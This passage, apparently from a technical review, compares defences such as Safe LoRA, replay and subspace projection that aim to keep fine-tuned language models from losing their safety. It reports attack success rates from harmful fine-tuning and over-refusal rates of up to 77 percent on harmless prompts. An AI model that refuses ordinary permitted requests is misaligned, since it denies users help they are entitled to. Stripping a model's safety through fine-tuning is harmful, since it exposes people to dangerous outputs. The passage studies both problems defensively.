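Kim and colleagues also combined WSR-Tune with other defences. Adding it to SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the training data, lowered Llama-2-7B's ASR from 13.55 to 9.53 percent and slightly raised accuracy. They conclude that the benefits are complementary. But WSR-Tune alone had a lower ASR, 6.90 percent, than this combination or the two others they tried on this model.

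### Safe LoRA and replay over several tasks

Replay, a defence that uses no subspace, provides a comparison. It mixes stored examples into the training data for each new task. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples per task. For replay, they added 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers.

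They separated two ways of learning from these 500 examples. Supervised replay trains the model on the written answers, while distillation penalises departures from the original model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token. They tested each method alone, both together and neither, in a factorial design.

They applied Safe LoRA, with a threshold of 0.5, to the adapters saved from ordinary training. The table shows averages over three task orders. Attack success rate (ASR) is measured on 240 HarmBench requests, and over-refusal is the share of 500 harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the model refused.

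| Method | Mistral, ASR (%) | Mistral, over-refusal (%) | Llama, ASR (%) | Llama, over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 72.4 | – | 20.3 | 43.7 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both kinds of replay | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

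Supervised replay gave by far the lowest ASR on Mistral, but the model refused two thirds of the harmless prompts. Distillation brought both models back close to where they started, so it suits a model that was safe to begin with. Task scores were similar across ordinary training and the replay methods, so they did not reflect the over-refusal.

On Llama, ordinary training raised ASR by 32.5 points and lowered over-refusal by 61.3 points. Safe LoRA reversed 55 percent of the rise in ASR and 53 percent of the drop in over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe this result as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. A simpler explanation is that moving the model roughly halfway back to its original weights could produce the same pattern, without any directions specific to safety.

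The threshold test on Mistral suggests the same thing. In one task order, thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gave ASRs of 77.5, 72.9 and 77.5 percent. A threshold of 1.0, which projects essentially every matrix, gave 50.4 percent, close to the original model's 52.1. This is the expected result if projection nearly erased the adapters. The study did not measure performance on the three tasks after projection, which would have settled the question.

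Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that they did not tune the threshold for each model, and they call the experiment a sensitivity study rather than a tuned comparison with replay. The order of operations also put Safe LoRA at a disadvantage, because they trained each later adapter on top of a model without projection but then applied it to one with projection.

Their measurements of the refusal direction are relevant to subspaces built from activation contrasts. On Mistral, distillation kept the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original, but ASR was 46.7 percent. After supervised replay, the similarity was 0.718 and ASR was 1.0 percent. Preserving a direction can preserve the original model's behaviour, including its unsafe answers, so it is a poor target when the original model was not very safe.

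### Why published scores rarely isolate the construction

AsFT's results depend heavily on the experimental setup. In the GuardSpace experiments, it raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on school mathematics from 23.8 percent with LoRA to 26.0 percent. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, with the same model and task, it lowered accuracy from 36.16 to 19.71 percent. The construction was nominally the same, but the experiments differed in the amount of training data, the settings and the share of harmful examples.

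Several differences of this kind affect nearly every comparison.

- **Amount removed.** SPF leaves most of an unrelated update intact, while Safe LoRA's fast substitute can nearly erase it. A gap in ASR between the two may reflect this difference alone.
- **Thresholds.** Papers have run Safe LoRA with thresholds of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.5, although a value that suits one model may not suit another.
- **Learning rates.** Zhang and colleagues trained SPF at 0.00002, while Kim and colleagues used 0.0003 for LoRA. A higher rate usually gives a larger update, which does more damage for a defence to prevent.
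- **Safety data.** If some of the test prompts resemble a method's safety data, the score also reflects that resemblance.
- **Judges.** Phrase matching favours defences that preserve refusal wording.

Results can also depend on details that a paper might not vary. In the sequential study, Llama's final ASR under ordinary training ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent depending on the order of the same three tasks.

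### A fair test

One existing experiment controls for how much of the fine-tuning update a projection removes. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples, then applied a projection like Safe LoRA's to every trained matrix. As a control, it instead scaled each matrix's original update down to the norm left after projection, without changing the update's direction. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused, as a range over three training seeds. The original model refused 92 to 96 percent.

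| Repair | Norm left (%) | All matrices, 5 epochs (%) | Attention only, 3 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection | 8–17 | 88–96 | 80–94 |
| Shrinking to the same norm | 8–17 | 48–78 | 28–70 |
| Random subspace | 42–46 | 2–36 | 2–22 |

Shrinking alone restored a large part of the refusals, but projection restored more, so the directions of the weight difference contributed something here. The random subspace is a weaker control because it left several times as much of the update in place. The threshold also mattered, since projection at 0.5 restored refusal on at most 4 percent of requests. The training data was entirely harmful, so this test can't measure whether projection would have kept a useful skill.

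A fuller test could compare all the constructions on the same finished adapters.

1. **Train the adapters.** Choose an aligned model with a public base checkpoint, and train it on a useful task with a small share of harmful examples. Repeat with several seeds. Every construction then has the same damage to repair.
2. **Build the subspaces.** Compute one from the weight difference, one from safety gradients and one from activations, using the same safety prompts for the last two. Compare output-side subspaces with one another and input-side subspaces with one another, since the two sides restrict different things.
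3. **Remove equal amounts.** In each layer, add directions until the subspace contains a fixed share of the update's squared norm, such as 5 percent, then remove that part. Repeat for other shares to obtain a curve that does not depend on a chosen threshold.
4. **Add controls.** Remove the same share with a random subspace. Build another subspace from harmless prompts with answers as short and uniform as the refusals, which would show whether the safety content matters.
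5. **Measure the results.** Use one judge and new harmful prompts, including jailbreaks. Measure the user's task, general knowledge and over-refusal on the same models.

Subspaces that remove the same amount of an update can differ widely in their number of directions. According to Zhang and colleagues, projecting out k random directions out of d keeps on average at least 1 − k/d of the update's squared norm. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, a random subspace would need about 205 directions to remove 5 percent of the squared norm, while a well-chosen one might need only a few. Repeating the test with equal numbers of directions would separate the effect of which directions are removed from the effect of how many.

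Uniform shrinking needs two versions. If projection removes 5 percent of the update's squared norm, the remaining update has 97.5 percent of the original length, but the removed part has 22 percent of that length. One version scales the original update to 97.5 percent, which matches the length of what remains after projection. The other scales it to 78 percent, which removes a part as long as the one projection removes.

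Researchers should compare a defended model's over-refusal with that of the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. Otherwise, a defence that only restores Llama-3's original over-refusal would appear to have caused it. A useful summary is the share of each fine-tuning effect that the defence reverses. Safe LoRA reversed almost equal shares of the rise in ASR and the fall in over-refusal. A selective defence would reverse most of the rise in ASR while leaving the gain on the user's task nearly intact.

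The number of prompts limits how small a difference such a test can detect. At an ASR of 10 percent, 240 prompts give a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a two-point difference between methods could easily be sampling noise. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.9 points, not counting variation between training runs.

Correcting adapters after training tests what a subspace contains, but not whether it can protect refusals during training. A comparison should therefore also include new training runs restricted using the same subspaces, with the same number of learning-rate trials for each subspace.
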